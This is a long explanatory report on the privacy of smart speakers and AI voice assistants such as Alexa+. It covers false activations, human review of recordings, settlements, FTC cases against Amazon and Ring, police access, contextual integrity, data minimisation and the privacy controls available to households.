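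Participants rated 48.8% of the guesses as accurate and another 16.7% as somewhat accurate. The researchers compare this with a study in which data brokers, companies that trade in personal data, were right about people's age and gender 24.4% of the time. The comparison is weak because the brokers had to answer a set question about everyone, while the app could choose what to guess. In addition, about a quarter of the app's guesses concerned "you or someone close to you", which is easier to get right. Still, most people would be alarmed if a stranger could correctly name an illness from a calendar, even if the stranger was wrong half the time.

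The guesses often concerned other people, including participants' children and partners. Importing a contact list also exposes other people's information, but here the company may learn about a relative's health as well as their phone number.

Both studies used open models much weaker than today's best. Current systems could probably infer more from the same data, but their inferences may still reflect stereotypes.

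Device records can also be used to build profiles. A person who closely reads the times a household's locks and lamps are used can infer a likely routine, and software can now do the same. *Knowledge Graph-Guided Temporal Behavior Interpretation with a Local LLM Agent* (2026) describes a small language model that turns logs from motion, door and other sensors into daily summaries, then interprets how behavior changes over several days. The researchers tested it on a Raspberry Pi, so the data wouldn't have to leave the home. But anyone else who obtained the logs could run a similar model on them.

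The same approach can limit what a provider learns. *Towards Privacy-Preserving and Personalized Smart Homes via Tailored Small Language Models* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes a smart-home assistant built to answer requests on a device in the home. Users who aren't satisfied with an answer can choose to send less sensitive requests to a larger model on a remote server.

### Hints in what an assistant sends

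An assistant can also reveal a trait to an outside company without stating it. For example, if it books a hotel for someone with diabetes and requests a refrigerator for medical supplies and a low-sugar breakfast, the hotel can guess that the guest has diabetes.

*InferPriv* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens with five recent models. The researchers gave each model the stored records of an invented user, including a few that pointed to one sensitive fact, such as a health condition, a religion or money trouble. The model then handled a routine task that didn't require the sensitive fact, such as arranging a flight or a company dinner. A second model read only the reply and made three guesses about the user. The researchers counted its correct guesses and subtracted those it made when the records contained no sensitive fact.

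When instructed to protect privacy, OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol never named the sensitive fact, but the second model could still guess it in 25% of cases. For Anthropic's Sonnet-5.5 and Google's Gemini-3.8-Flash, the rate was about 16%. A case counted if any of five replies gave the fact away, so the risk from a single message is lower. Without the privacy instructions, the rates for all five models were higher, from 19% to 61%.

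The models could have met the same needs while revealing less, for instance by checking whether the room had a refrigerator without including what it was for. *InferPriv* didn't test Alexa+, but Alexa+ performs similar tasks and may send details from earlier conversations to a skill's developer. A developer could learn about a user's illness this way even if Amazon never shared a medical record.

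### The missing tests of Alexa+ and Gemini for Home

Both persona studies ended before Alexa+ and Gemini for Home reached customers, so their results are evidence of how Amazon and Google treated requests to older assistants, not current ones. Hively (2026) reports in *Amazon Prime comes with an Alexa upgrade you should know about* that all Prime members now get Alexa+ free, so it is no longer a niche product.

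No comparable public test of Alexa+ seems to have appeared. The older method of playing 30 separate commands to an Echo can't reveal what Amazon learns from a long conversation about a divorce, or from an emailed school newsletter. Researchers would need to hold matching conversations using several accounts, mention the divorce in only some of them, and compare the recommendations, the ads and the data that Amazon returns. They would also need to repeat each conversation many times, because a language model can respond differently to the same words.

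## Who else can obtain the data, and the harm that has followed

The household chose to deal with Amazon, but contractors, skill developers, relatives, police and thieves can also obtain the household's recordings and device records. The evidence of harm varies. In a few cases, a company has confirmed what went wrong. Companies also admit to other practices that nobody has shown to have hurt anyone. Many claims come from lawsuits that ended before a court ruled on them, and some of the most feared risks remain hypothetical.

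### Recordings that start by mistake

In 2020, two research teams measured how often false activations happen by playing recorded speech to smart speakers.

For *When Speakers Are All Ears* (2020), Dubois, Kolcun and colleagues played 134 hours of television shows to speakers running Alexa, Google Assistant, Siri and Microsoft's Cortana, twice in the United States and twice in Britain. A camera recorded when each speaker lit up, and the researchers compared this with network traffic and, for Amazon and Google, with the recordings listed in the account.

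The highest observed rate was 0.95 false activations an hour, but this was far from typical. In the US tests, the worst speaker, a Cortana device, had 54 distinct false activations, an average of no more than about 0.4 an hour. Most false activations were short, but on some devices one in ten lasted at least 10 seconds, long enough to capture someone describing a diagnosis.

Most of the false activations happened in fewer than a quarter of the repeated tests, so a household can't easily learn which words to avoid.

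In *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?* (2020), Schönherr, Golla and colleagues used 13 days of television, news, read speech and dinner conversations. They counted a trigger only if they could reproduce it and nobody had said the wake word or a related word, such as "Alexander".

| Wake word | Confirmed false triggers in 13 days of audio |
|---|---|
| Cortana | 198 |
| Alexa | 100 |
| Computer (Echo) | 80 |
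| Amazon (Echo) | 67 |
| Echo | 43 |
| OK Google or Hey Google | 23 |
| Hey Siri | 9 |

The paper's text gives lower figures for most of these, apparently because it leaves out the dinner conversations. Typical mistakes were hearing "a lesson" as "Alexa" and "a city" as "Hey Siri".

The two studies differ on which devices are worst. Apple's HomePod did best among the English-language smart speakers in the second study, but it had 51 false activations in the first, almost as many as the Cortana speaker. Dubois and colleagues counted "Siri" without "Hey" as a mistake and included triggers they couldn't reproduce, which may explain part of the difference. The length of the wake word probably matters too. *A Practical Survey on Emerging Threats from AI-driven Voice Attacks* (2023) found that Alexa was the easiest assistant to wake with similar-sounding words, mainly because its wake word is short.

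Neither team measured a real home. A television show has almost constant dialogue, while a kitchen may be silent most of the day. *Not All Speech Is Intent* (2026) used 3,667 recent interactions with a commercial assistant, and 1,309 of them (36%) were unintentional. This was one company's research dataset and may contain an unusual number of mistakes, so 36% isn't a rate for ordinary households either.

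### How much audio a false activation sends

Schönherr and colleagues gained full access to the software of a first-generation Echo. The software scored each sound from 0 to 1 for how closely it matched the wake word, and the Echo began streaming when the score was above 0.57. The threshold dropped to 0.43 while the Echo was playing music or in a call. The lower threshold helps the Echo detect a command over the noise, but also makes it more likely to start streaming by mistake.

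About half of the false triggers, depending on the wake word, also passed the second check on Amazon's servers, and the Echo could then upload 10 seconds of speech or more. Even when the servers rejected a trigger, the Echo had already uploaded one or two seconds of sound.

A recording of a few seconds usually has no consequences, but at least one false activation has caused proven harm. In 2018, Amazon confirmed a report by the Seattle television station KIRO 7 that an Echo in Portland, Oregon, had recorded a couple's conversation and sent it to one of the husband's employees. According to Amazon, the Echo mistook something in the conversation for its wake word, then misheard further words as a request to send a message, the name of a contact and a confirmation.

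### Staff and contractors who review recordings

Amazon says that people review what it calls an "extremely small sample" of Alexa interactions. In Amazon's example, a reviewer notices that Alexa gave the weather for Boston to someone who had asked about Austin. Such errors are hard to find without a person checking, but the reviewer also hears whatever else is in the recording.

Most customers learned only in 2019 that people were listening to voice assistant recordings. Bloomberg reported in April that Amazon employed teams to listen to Alexa recordings. In July, the Belgian broadcaster VRT obtained more than 1,000 Google Assistant recordings from a contractor and found that 153 of them came from false activations. Later that month, the Guardian reported that Apple's contractors had heard medical details and couples having sex. Many companies then paused their review programs.

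Google replied that its reviewers heard only about 0.2% of recordings. A reviewer is therefore unlikely to hear any particular request, but 0.2% of a billion requests is two million. The VRT case also shows that a reviewer can pass recordings on, and journalists found some of the people in them.

The companies later changed their defaults in different ways. Apple now keeps audio only from users who opt in. *Covert Surveillance in Smart Devices* (Shouli, Bobkova and Shrestha, 2025) reports that human review at Amazon is on unless the customer turns it off.

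### What the Apple and Google settlements established

The 2019 reports led to class actions against Apple and Google. Both companies settled, and both deny doing anything wrong.

| | Apple | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Settlement fund | $95 million | $68 million |
| People covered | US owners and buyers of Siri devices whose private conversations Apple obtained through an unintended activation | US buyers of Google's own devices; also users and people living with them whose speech Google recorded by mistake or gave to outside reviewers |
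| Period | September 2014 to December 2024 | May 2016 to March 2026 |
| Final approval | Autumn 2025 | October 13, 2026 |
| Payments | Under way | Only after the court enters judgment |

Apple's settlement covers unintended activations of Siri on iPhones, computers, watches and televisions as well as speakers. The approval order in *Lopez v. Apple, Inc* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, is dated September 22, but *The Courts Granted Final Approval for Apple Siri Litigation for $95 Million*, from Lowey, a law firm that represented the plaintiffs, gives October 16. IBTimes UK's *Apple's Siri Payments Begin After Claims the Assistant Recorded Personal Moments* reports that claimants have since received payments.

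Fortune (2025) reported that the plaintiffs' lawyers estimated Apple could owe about $1.5 billion if it lost at trial. The settlement was about 6% of that. The gap could reflect a weak case, a wish to avoid years of appeals or an inflated estimate, so the settlement amount is weak evidence of how much harm people suffered.

In the Google case, about 1.49 million people had filed claims by the August 27, 2026, deadline, according to *Google's $68m Assistant privacy settlement wins final court approval* (Rijo, 2026). The lawyers will receive about $22.7 million in fees and $1 million in costs. That leaves at most about $44 million, or less than $30 per claim on average.

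Someone who bought a Google device can expect about $18 to $56, while someone who claims only that Google recorded their private speech can expect about $2 to $10. The difference follows from how the case developed. In 2022 the judge let device buyers sue as a group for breach of contract and unfair competition, but she refused to certify groups for people whose speech Google had recorded by mistake or shared with reviewers. Those people became a class only through the settlement, which gives them one point in its payment formula, compared with four for each device bought.

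Neither court decided whether the company had broken the law. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Notice of Proposed Class Action Settlement* told Google users this. The false activations are well documented, but the claim that they violated users' legal rights remains an allegation.

### Skill developers

Alexa has more than 100,000 skills, most of them from outside developers. A skill needs a customer's permission to get the name, email address or location in their Amazon account. But it can also ask the person aloud, as *Privacy by Voice* (Sabir, S.B. and colleagues, 2026) points out. A fitness skill can ask for someone's age and store the answer without Amazon showing any permission request.

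Sabir and colleagues cite an analysis of 65,000 skills, which found that 21.7% of them, or about 14,000, asked for data their function didn't seem to need. Of these requests, 18.6% were made in conversation. The analysis is evidence of excessive collection, but it doesn't show what the developers did with the data.

People often mistake skills for Amazon's own features, so they may trust a question from an unknown developer as if Amazon had asked it. The researchers tested 20 versions of a privacy notice with 160 Alexa users, who tended to prefer a spoken notice in Alexa's usual voice before the skill asked its question. Such a notice would add a few seconds to a conversation, which seems reasonable when a skill asks for a date of birth but would be tedious before every question in a quiz.

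Alexa+ may give a developer details from a user's earlier conversations without the developer asking for them. Users can refuse to answer a skill's question, but they may not know when Amazon adds these details to a request. Amazon acknowledges the practice, but there seems to be no public case of it harming anyone.

Amazon's assurance that developers don't receive voice recordings also has an exception. A feature called Voice Comments lets a user record a message of up to 40 seconds for a radio or podcast host. Amazon sends the recording to the skill's developer, and the host may broadcast it. The user chooses to send the message but can't delete it afterward.

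### Partners, guests and domestic workers

Someone who lives in the home can get the data without breaking into a device or account, because they may already know the password, be listed on the account or have set up the devices themselves.

In 2018, the New York Times interviewed more than 30 people about smart-home devices and domestic abuse, including victims, lawyers and shelter workers. One woman's air conditioner turned off without her touching it, and another woman's front-door code changed every day. An abuser can use an ordinary app to frighten or monitor someone, even after moving out. These firsthand accounts describe serious harm but don't show how common it is.

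Someone could misuse Alexa's Emergency Assist in the same way as Drop In and device history. With Emergency Assist, an Echo can detect sounds such as breaking glass and let the subscriber listen to them in the Alexa app. This is useful when nobody should be at home, but a controlling partner could also use it to listen after an argument.

Voice profiles don't reliably prevent such misuse. Schönherr and colleagues note that companies designed them for convenience rather than security, and that a similar voice or a recording can fool them. A profile may stop Alexa from accidentally reading one person's calendar to another, but a determined relative could get past it.

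Guests and domestic workers have even less control. A nanny may spend 40 hours a week near an Echo that her employer manages. The employer can replay her requests and any parts of her phone calls recorded during false activations. She may not know this, or she may know but fear losing her job if she objects.

The two settlements also largely excluded such people. Apple's covered only owners and buyers of devices. Google's covered people who shared a home with a user, but not a cleaner who lived elsewhere or a dinner guest. A guest recorded in the same false activation as the host could claim payment only if they had a qualifying device or account of their own.

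### Children's recordings

A child's requests can show what the child fears, what they are learning and when they are home. Requiring a parent's permission offers little protection if the company doesn't delete the child's data when a parent asks.

In a 2023 case, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that Amazon kept children's voice recordings indefinitely unless a parent requested deletion, and even then sometimes kept the transcripts. The FTC said this violated the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, which lets companies keep the data of children under 13 only as long as they reasonably need it. It argued that the recordings were valuable to Amazon for training Alexa because children speak differently from adults.

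Amazon paid a $25 million civil penalty but denied breaking the law. Under the order, it must delete inactive child profiles unless a parent asks to keep them. It also may not create or improve products using voice data that a customer has asked it to delete. Amazon said it would treat a profile as inactive after 18 months.

The penalty shows that regulators considered the violation serious, but it doesn't show that anyone used a recording to hurt a child. There is a similar gap in the 171 papers on covert recording and young people's privacy that Shouli and colleagues reviewed. Most discussed regulation, while fewer examined how anyone had used or exploited the recordings.

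Their review concludes that smart devices have been "covertly capturing" personal data, but it counts accidental activations as covert capture. The difference matters to a parent deciding whether to keep an Echo in a child's room, because a device that secretly records children should not be there at all, while one that sometimes starts by mistake needs a mute button and a short retention period.

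### Police and courts

Police in the United States generally need a warrant to obtain recordings from a provider. In 2015, a man died in a hot tub at his friend James Bates's home in Bentonville, Arkansas, and prosecutors sought the recordings from Bates's Echo. Amazon gave them some account information but refused to provide the audio until Bates agreed in 2017. Prosecutors dropped the murder charge against him later that year. In 2018, a New Hampshire judge ordered Amazon to provide two days of Echo recordings from a house where two women had been killed.

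An Echo is unlikely to have recorded an entire crime, because it normally streams only requests and false activations. Records from other devices may be more useful to investigators. In the Arkansas case, a connected water meter recorded 140 gallons of use between 1 and 3 a.m., and prosecutors suspected that Bates had been washing away evidence. Records from the household's lamp and lock could support an alibi or make an innocent evening look suspicious.

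Companies can also give data to police without a warrant in an emergency. In July 2022, Amazon told US Senator Ed Markey that Ring had done so 11 times that year without the camera owners' consent, and that each case involved an imminent danger of death or serious injury. A fast response could save a kidnapped child, but the owner has to trust the company's judgment of what counts as an emergency.

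A spouse's lawyer might also request an Alexa history in a divorce or custody case. Automatic deletion reduces this risk because Amazon can't provide data it no longer has.

### Ring employees and account break-ins

The best-documented cases of strangers watching people at home involve cameras. In a separate 2023 case, the FTC alleged that Ring had given every employee, and hundreds of contractors in Ukraine, access to all its customers' videos. According to the complaint, one employee spent several months in 2017 watching thousands of recordings from cameras belonging to at least 81 women. Many of the cameras were in bedrooms and bathrooms. In 2020, Ring had told US senators that it had fired employees for looking at customers' videos without a proper reason.

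According to the complaint, outsiders also got into the accounts of about 55,000 US customers between January 2019 and March 2020, often by trying passwords stolen from other companies. Some threatened families and shouted insults at children through the cameras. The FTC said Ring had known about such attacks but had been slow to require stronger protection.

Amazon denied that Ring had broken the law, but Ring agreed to pay $5.8 million. The order required Ring to delete customer videos and facial data that it had obtained before 2018 and improperly used, along with any products it had developed from them. Ring also had to set up a privacy and security program that limits employees' access to videos and requires multi-factor authentication, such as a code sent to the user's phone. In 2024 the FTC used the money to refund about $5.6 million to more than 117,000 customers.

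A company can also expose recordings without a break-in, by sending them to the wrong person when it answers a data request. The Washington Post reported in 2018 that an Alexa user in Germany asked Amazon for his own data and received 1,700 recordings of a stranger (cited in Khezresmaeilzadeh et al.). Amazon blamed "human error".

*PowerCut and Obfuscator* (2018) warns that someone who took over a smart speaker's software could turn it into a listening device. For most households this is a possibility rather than a documented harm, and an attacker is much more likely to get in through a reused password.

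### Lawsuits over voices used to train AI

In nine lawsuits in Chicago, journalists, podcasters and audiobook narrators accuse companies including Amazon, Apple and Meta of using recordings of their voices to train AI without permission, according to The American Bazaar's *Apple, Meta, and 7 tech giants face lawsuit over AI voice training* (August 2026). The plaintiffs rely partly on an Illinois law that requires consent before a company collects biometric data such as a voiceprint. The law sets damages of $1,000 for each negligent violation and $5,000 for each intentional or reckless one.

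These are allegations about recordings that were available online, not about requests to a smart speaker. Apple's lawyers replied that the plaintiffs had offered no facts to suggest that Apple had used their recordings. Meta called the claim against it incorrect.

Amazon acknowledges that it trains its models on Alexa users' interactions. It's less clear whether everyone who speaks near an Echo has agreed to this. A similar question arises in *Thompson v. SoundHound AI*, a case described in *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply* (Bleicher and Landis, 2026). The plaintiff called a Chipotle restaurant and says she didn't know that another company's voice agent was transcribing her words and keeping them to improve its AI.

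Such cases can fail if the plaintiffs can't show a specific injury. In July 2026, a court dismissed *Thele v. Google*, a suit over Gemini's access to Gmail and other services, because the plaintiffs hadn't explained how they were harmed or identified any personal information that Gemini had accessed. They have since amended their complaint. People who suspect that an assistant misused their data face the same difficulty, since the company usually holds the records that could prove it.

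### Whether devices record every conversation for advertising

The lawsuits gave some support to the common belief that devices listen all day to choose ads, although the alleged recordings were occasional mistakes, not constant. Insurance Journal's *Google Settles Google Assistant Privacy Lawsuit for $68 Million* (2026) reports that users accused Google of recording private conversations after false activations and using them for targeted ads. Google denied using the recordings in this way, according to TechRepublic's *Google to Pay $68M in Privacy Lawsuit Over Recorded Conversations*, and the settlement left the question undecided.

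Controlled tests provide better evidence and count against the belief. When Dubois and colleagues tested Amazon and Google speakers, the lights matched the recordings in the account in at least 96% of false activations. Four times, a speaker lit up but no recording appeared in the account, and in three of these cases the network traffic suggested that the speaker had sent audio. Once, a recording appeared although the camera footage showed no light. The researchers found no hidden wake words and didn't consider the risk of secret recording significant.

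The amount of data also makes constant recording unlikely. When someone spoke to an Echo Dot, its traffic peaked at 15 kilobytes a second or more. Its traffic never exceeded 9 kilobytes a second during a week when nobody used it. Streaming at 15 kilobytes a second all day would use about 1.3 gigabytes, which would be easy to see in a home's network traffic.

A speaker could send much less data if it converted speech to text on the device. The first-generation Echo probably couldn't do this, since listening for the wake word alone took about half of its processor's time. Newer devices are more powerful, and both studies predate Alexa+, so the tests are worth repeating.

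However, Schönherr and colleagues found that a Xiaomi speaker sold in China seemed to upload sounds that only resembled its wake word, without turning on its light. In 2017, a faulty touch control made some early Google Home Mini speakers record almost constantly. Google disabled the control after a journalist noticed thousands of recordings in his account.

The Echo also collected data that could reveal what people watch. To avoid responding to "Alexa" in a commercial, it compared sounds with a stored list of about 50 audio fingerprints, mostly from Amazon's own ads, and reported matches to Amazon. The researchers warned that Amazon could use these reports to build viewing profiles, but they found no evidence that it did.

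An ad that seems to follow a private conversation usually has a simpler possible explanation than eavesdropping. Someone may have searched for the product, another person in the home may have bought it, or the ad may have appeared earlier without anyone noticing. Amazon also openly uses some Alexa requests to choose ads. If the household sees battery ads next week, its battery order is the most likely reason.

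## Deciding which data a function needs, and limiting the rest

Companies often hold data that a request never needed, or keep data long after they have carried out the request. To find such data, the household can ask four questions about each function-data pair:

1. Does the function fail without the data?
2. Would a less precise version do, or one that the company deletes sooner?
3. Could the data stay in the home?
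4. Does everyone who receives the data need it for the purpose of the request?

Amazon needs the household's address to deliver the battery order. One address is enough, and Amazon needs it only until the household can no longer return the batteries. The address has to leave the home so that the delivery company's driver can find the door, but advertisers don't need it for that.

If a function works without a piece of data, that data is optional. Optional data can still be worth sharing. For example, a purchase history saves time for someone who reorders the same cat food every month. But the household should be able to refuse to share it.

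### When a recipient fits the purpose

The question about recipients is the hardest, because the answer depends on more than how sensitive the data is. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity holds that a flow of information preserves privacy when it fits the norms of the setting it came from. *Position* (2025), which argues that AI researchers have applied the theory poorly to language models, gives the example of a patient who tells the emergency services about an illness in confidence. The information is very sensitive, but most people find this flow acceptable.

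*Privacy Cards for Surfacing Mental Models and Exploring Privacy Concerns* (2026) explains that Nissenbaum doesn't equate privacy with secrecy, access controls or informed consent. A flow of data can therefore be inappropriate even if someone tapped "allow".

The theory describes each flow of data by five parameters. The table applies them to two flows of data about the household's lamp. The unacceptable flow is hypothetical, and there is no sign that Amazon sends data this way.

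| Parameter | Acceptable flow | Unacceptable flow |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Amazon | Amazon |
| Recipient | The person who asked whether the lamp was on | A home insurer |
| Subject | The people in the household | The people in the household |
| Information type | Whether the lamp is on | The times it went on and off for a year |
| Transmission principle (the terms of the flow) | In answer to a request | Sold without the household's knowledge, to set its premium |

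An insurer has no part in controlling a lamp. One person whom Zhang and colleagues interviewed objected to lamp data going to an insurer, "even if anonymized".

The recipient can also be someone in the room. *Personalizing Agent Privacy Decisions via Logical Entailment* (2025) describes an AI agent that compares requests for a user's data with a list of general norms. The list has separate norms for people, such as visitors, and for organizations, such as the provider, skill developers, advertisers and police. Under these norms, it is inappropriate to give a visitor someone's voice command history.

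Contextual integrity is harder to apply to new technology because it starts from norms that people already share, and few people have settled expectations about a speaker that remembers conversations. Norms can also change for the worse. If every company sold lamp data, people might come to expect it. Nissenbaum therefore also considers whether a flow of data serves the purpose and values of its setting. This test counts against the insurer, but people can still disagree about closer cases, such as a parent who checks when a teenager turned off the light.

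### How risky people think these flows are

Zhang and colleagues surveyed 412 people in China, asking each to rate 35 to 40 function-data pairs from 1 (least risky) to 7 (most risky) for several places the data might go. They then interviewed 40 of the participants.

| Where the data goes | Average perceived risk |
|---|---|
| Stays on the device | 4.59 |
| Moves within the home | 4.55 |
| Travels over the internet | 4.89 |
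| Provider | 4.66 |
| Third parties | 4.85 |

The researchers write that perceived risk "surged" when data crossed these boundaries, but the increases were small. Sending data over the internet instead of keeping it in the home added 0.34 points on a seven-point scale, and sharing it with third parties instead of only the provider added 0.19. Even data that never left the device scored above the middle of the scale. The questionnaire's instruction to consider every possible harm, including illegal trading and surveillance, may have raised all the scores.

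The differences are statistically significant, so they are unlikely to be due to chance. It is less clear how consistently participants agreed. On a scale from 0 to 1, the paper reports agreement of 0.73 to 0.81 about where data travels within each of the five groups of functions, but only 0.16 overall. If nearly everyone thought the internet was riskiest for every group of functions, the overall figure should also be high. The paper doesn't explain why it is so much lower.

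The ratings support judging each pair of data type and function separately. In online shopping, participants rated payment information at 5.28 and preferences at 4.69. They rated the same type of location data at 4.65 for food recommendations, 4.89 for shopping and 4.90 for maps. Perceived risk also seemed to depend on whether the function needed the data. Sending a location out of the home to order a taxi, which requires one, raised perceived risk by only 0.28, while sending account information out to view a map raised it by 0.56.

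However, participants also tended to rate data as riskier when they considered it important to the function. These findings are compatible because the data a function needs can also be sensitive. For example, an order can't go through without a card number, which a thief would want more than a list of favorite brands.

When told in the questionnaire that the data was encrypted, participants rated sending it over the internet about the same as keeping it at home. Encryption may have reassured them too much, because it protects a request on its way to Amazon but doesn't limit what Amazon does with it afterward.

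Anonymization helped less. It significantly lowered the perceived risk of sharing data with third parties in four of the five groups of functions, but in four groups that risk was still significantly higher than for data kept on the device. One participant said that "anonymous today might not be anonymous tomorrow". This concern is reasonable, because a few places and times can easily single out a phone's owner.

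All these figures measure perceived risk, not actual harm. One participant considered lamp data private only after realizing it could reveal sleep patterns. A low rating can therefore mean either that the data is harmless or that people don't know what it reveals. The participants were also unusually well educated (328 of the 412 had a bachelor's degree), and people in other countries may judge the same data flows differently.

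### Sorting the household's 25 pairs

The inventory lists 25 pairs for the household's five requests. Ten are required, 13 are optional and two aren't personal.

| Request | Required | Optional | Not personal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | Location | Schedule | Temperature, weather |
| Call | Account information, contact, content, voice | History | None |
| Order | Account information, location, payment information | Preference | None |
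| Health advice | Health information | Account information, daily routine, preference | None |
| Light | Device information | Daily routine, device layout, history, home layout, lightness, location, preference | None |

Some of these decisions are debatable. Account information is required for the call because a call has to start from a registered line or calling account, and for the order because the seller has to know whose order it is. It is optional for general sleep advice, which doesn't depend on who is asking, even though Amazon requires an account.

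Voice is required for the call only because the household wants to speak the command. Someone could dial the grandmother's number by hand instead.

The household did not ask for a personal sleep plan, which would require its daily routine, or ask Alexa to pick "the batteries I like", which might require its preferences. It also did not ask to return the last missed call, which would require a call history.

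The brightness of a living room lamp counts as personal data because it can suggest that someone is home. Alexa doesn't need this data to turn the lamp off.

A stricter household could treat account information and voice as optional for the call, which would leave eight required pairs. A more generous one could instead require daily routine for the health advice and preference for the order, which would bring the number of required pairs to 12. Neither choice would change the result for the lamp, which accounts for seven of the 13 optional pairs.

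The household's corrected map has 30 pairs, all personal, of which 14 are required and 16 are optional. The four added voice pairs are required until Alexa has carried out the spoken command. The added pairs for account information and purchase history are optional because the household can name the town, the lamp and the batteries it wants.

Even when data is required, Amazon may not need every detail or need to keep it for long. The next table applies the remaining questions to the ten required pairs from the inventory.

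| Required pair | Least data that works | Could it stay in the home? | Who needs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather, location | A town or postcode | The exact address could | The weather service |
| Call, account information | One registered line or calling account | No | The calling service |
| Call, contact | The grandmother's name and number | The name could | The calling service needs the number |
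| Call, content | Live sound that nobody stores | No | The grandmother |
| Call, voice | The command, until the call starts | Yes, with local speech recognition | The software that interprets it |
| Order, account information | A name and one way to contact the buyer | No | The seller |
| Order, location | One delivery address | No | The seller and delivery company |
| Order, payment information | One payment method, until the time for refunds ends | No | The payment processor |
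| Health advice, health information | "Trouble sleeping", without a name or diagnosis | Yes, if a local model answers | The software that answers |
| Light, device information | A way to reach one lamp | Yes | The lamp's controller |

Only the spoken command, the health question and the lamp's details could stay entirely in the home. For all other data, the household has to limit how much it sends and how long others keep that data.

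### What each control costs

Most of Alexa's privacy controls take away something useful. According to Amazon's *Change Your Alexa Privacy Settings*, customers can find the controls by asking an Echo "What are my privacy settings?" or by opening Alexa Privacy under More in the Alexa app.

| Control | What it limits | What the household loses |
|---|---|---|
| Microphone button | All audio, and presence detection | Every spoken request, including a call for help |
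| Phone permissions | New location data or contacts from the phone | Reminders tied to a place, or calls to anyone in the address book |
| Automatic deletion after 3 or 18 months | Older recordings, transcripts and typed requests | Older history, and possibly voice ID |
| Not saving recordings | Recordings, once Alexa has handled the request | Voice ID and the features that depend on it |
| A local system | Data that goes to a provider | Some accuracy, and the time to maintain it |

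Amazon says the microphone button cuts power to the microphones, which is a stronger safeguard than a software setting. Some people still don't trust it. *Unplug, Mute, Avoid* (Alorini, Wu and colleagues, 2025) studied 16 smart speaker users in Saudi Arabia, several of whom unplugged the device before a private conversation. Others moved it to a bedroom, where guests couldn't easily use it. That protects the owner's account from guests but puts a microphone in a more private room.

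Automatic deletion can take longer than the stated 3 or 18 months because Amazon counts from the last request in a chat, not from each request. Voice ID may stop working if Amazon deletes the recordings used to create the voice model.

Users can easily set an Echo to play a short tone whenever it sends audio to Amazon. The tone doesn't reduce what Amazon collects, but it helps people notice a false activation when they aren't looking at the device's light.

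Amazon has ended the Echo's option to process commands locally, so a household that wants to keep its commands at home needs a different system. *Towards Energy-Efficient and Low-Latency Voice-Controlled Smart Homes* (2025) proposes recognizing speech offline, which would also save the energy that routers and distant servers use to pass on a command.

Small local models still have trouble understanding commands. The smart-home assistant in *AdaHome* (Lim, Li and Stein, 2026) handled 86.7% of direct commands correctly. It did better than similar small systems and was up to three times faster. It also learned from users' feedback and followed their preferences 88% of the time in longer conversations.

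### What remains after deletion

If the household chooses not to save recordings, Amazon still keeps transcripts and typed requests for 30 days after the last interaction in a chat, unless someone deletes them sooner. A transcript of a question about chemotherapy reveals as much about the illness as the recording does.

Even after a customer deletes both the recordings and the transcripts, other data may remain:

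- records of what Alexa did, such as orders and reminders, and of products the customer searched for
- attachments, and notes that the customer asked Alexa to remember
- a copy of the transcript, if the customer reported a problem or tapped the thumbs-down icon
- data that skill developers hold, or that is stored on an Echo or phone
- copies that Amazon no longer links to the customer
- systems that Amazon trained on the data

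The thumbs-down copy is easy to overlook. Someone who complains that Alexa misheard a private remark gives Amazon a reason to keep the transcript.

Data is harder to remove once it has been used to train a model, because training adjusts the model's internal numbers and doesn't normally leave a separate record of each voice request that could be deleted. The household can stop Amazon from using its voice recordings to improve its services, but this works best before training. Amazon describes the setting as covering recordings and doesn't mention transcripts.

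Deletion also takes time, and Amazon may keep using the data for personalization until the deletion is complete. Customers who have switched their account to another country's Amazon store have to delete their Alexa history separately for each store.

Assistants that remember conversations over the long term can create further copies of them. Some store a conversation as an embedding, a list of numbers that lets software search by meaning. *REMORA* (2026), which describes a voice assistant for people who want help remembering things, argues that a conversation hasn't really been deleted if its embedding survives. The assistant's designers put everything in a single database to avoid this problem.

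In the survey behind *REMORA*, 92% of participants were concerned about a system keeping their conversation history, but 64% would accept a listening assistant that asked for consent. The designers conclude that people accept such a device in return for control. That is plausible, but the figures show only that many participants with this concern would still accept an assistant that asked for consent.

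### Whether people use the controls

In *Privacy Attitudes of Smart Speaker Users*, Malkin, Deatrick and colleagues (2019) surveyed 116 owners of Amazon and Google speakers and played them some of their own recordings. Before the survey, 56% didn't know they could review their recordings, and only about 8% had ever deleted any.

Most participants said they had never had privacy concerns about their speaker, and those who knew how to delete recordings but hadn't done so saw nothing worth deleting. This could be a sign of indifference, but after hearing specific recordings, 45% wanted to delete at least one, often because it included a child or had no further use. Participants found it acceptable for the company to keep 91% of the recordings for a week, but only 58% for a year.

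Amazon and Google have since introduced automatic deletion, so more people may now know about their options, but defaults probably matter more than awareness. De Clark and colleagues found that Amazon keeps recordings and transcripts indefinitely unless the customer deletes them or sets up automatic deletion.

People also have to find the right setting. In the audit by De Clark and colleagues, testers had trouble because Google put the control for voice history in the user's Google account and Apple put Siri's outside the Siri settings. Alexa's settings were the easiest to find. In the focus groups in *Convenience vs. Control* (2026), some young people didn't know where to find the controls, and one didn't care how companies used the data.

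*Privacy by Voice: Modeling Youth Privacy-Protective Behavior in Smart Voice Assistants* (Campbell and Shrestha, 2026) surveyed 469 Canadians aged 16 to 24. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants averaged 3.03 for protective behavior, such as deleting their history or refusing a feature. Confidence in using the controls predicted this behavior best, but only slightly better than concern about privacy. Trust in the companies had almost no direct effect.

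Teaching people to use the settings might therefore help, but the survey can't show that it would. People may become confident because they already use the controls. The participants also reported their own behavior, and about 40% of them rarely used a voice assistant.

Simpler controls may help too. Alorini and colleagues describe PriviFy, a prototype with physical knobs and buttons for privacy settings. People took less time to find the settings with it than in the Alexa app.

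### Blocking traffic that a device doesn't need

Someone who doesn't want to rely on a company's settings can block some of a device's connections at the home router, but this might stop the device from working. Mandalari, Dubois and colleagues (2021), in *Blocking without Breaking*, tested the effect of blocking on 31 devices. They blocked one internet destination at a time, restarted the device and tried its main function, repeating each test at least ten times. To test the smart speakers, they asked for the capital of Italy.

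Sixteen of the devices contacted at least one destination they didn't need for the test. An Echo Dot contacted ten destinations but needed only three. The researchers could block every third party they observed without stopping the function they tested.

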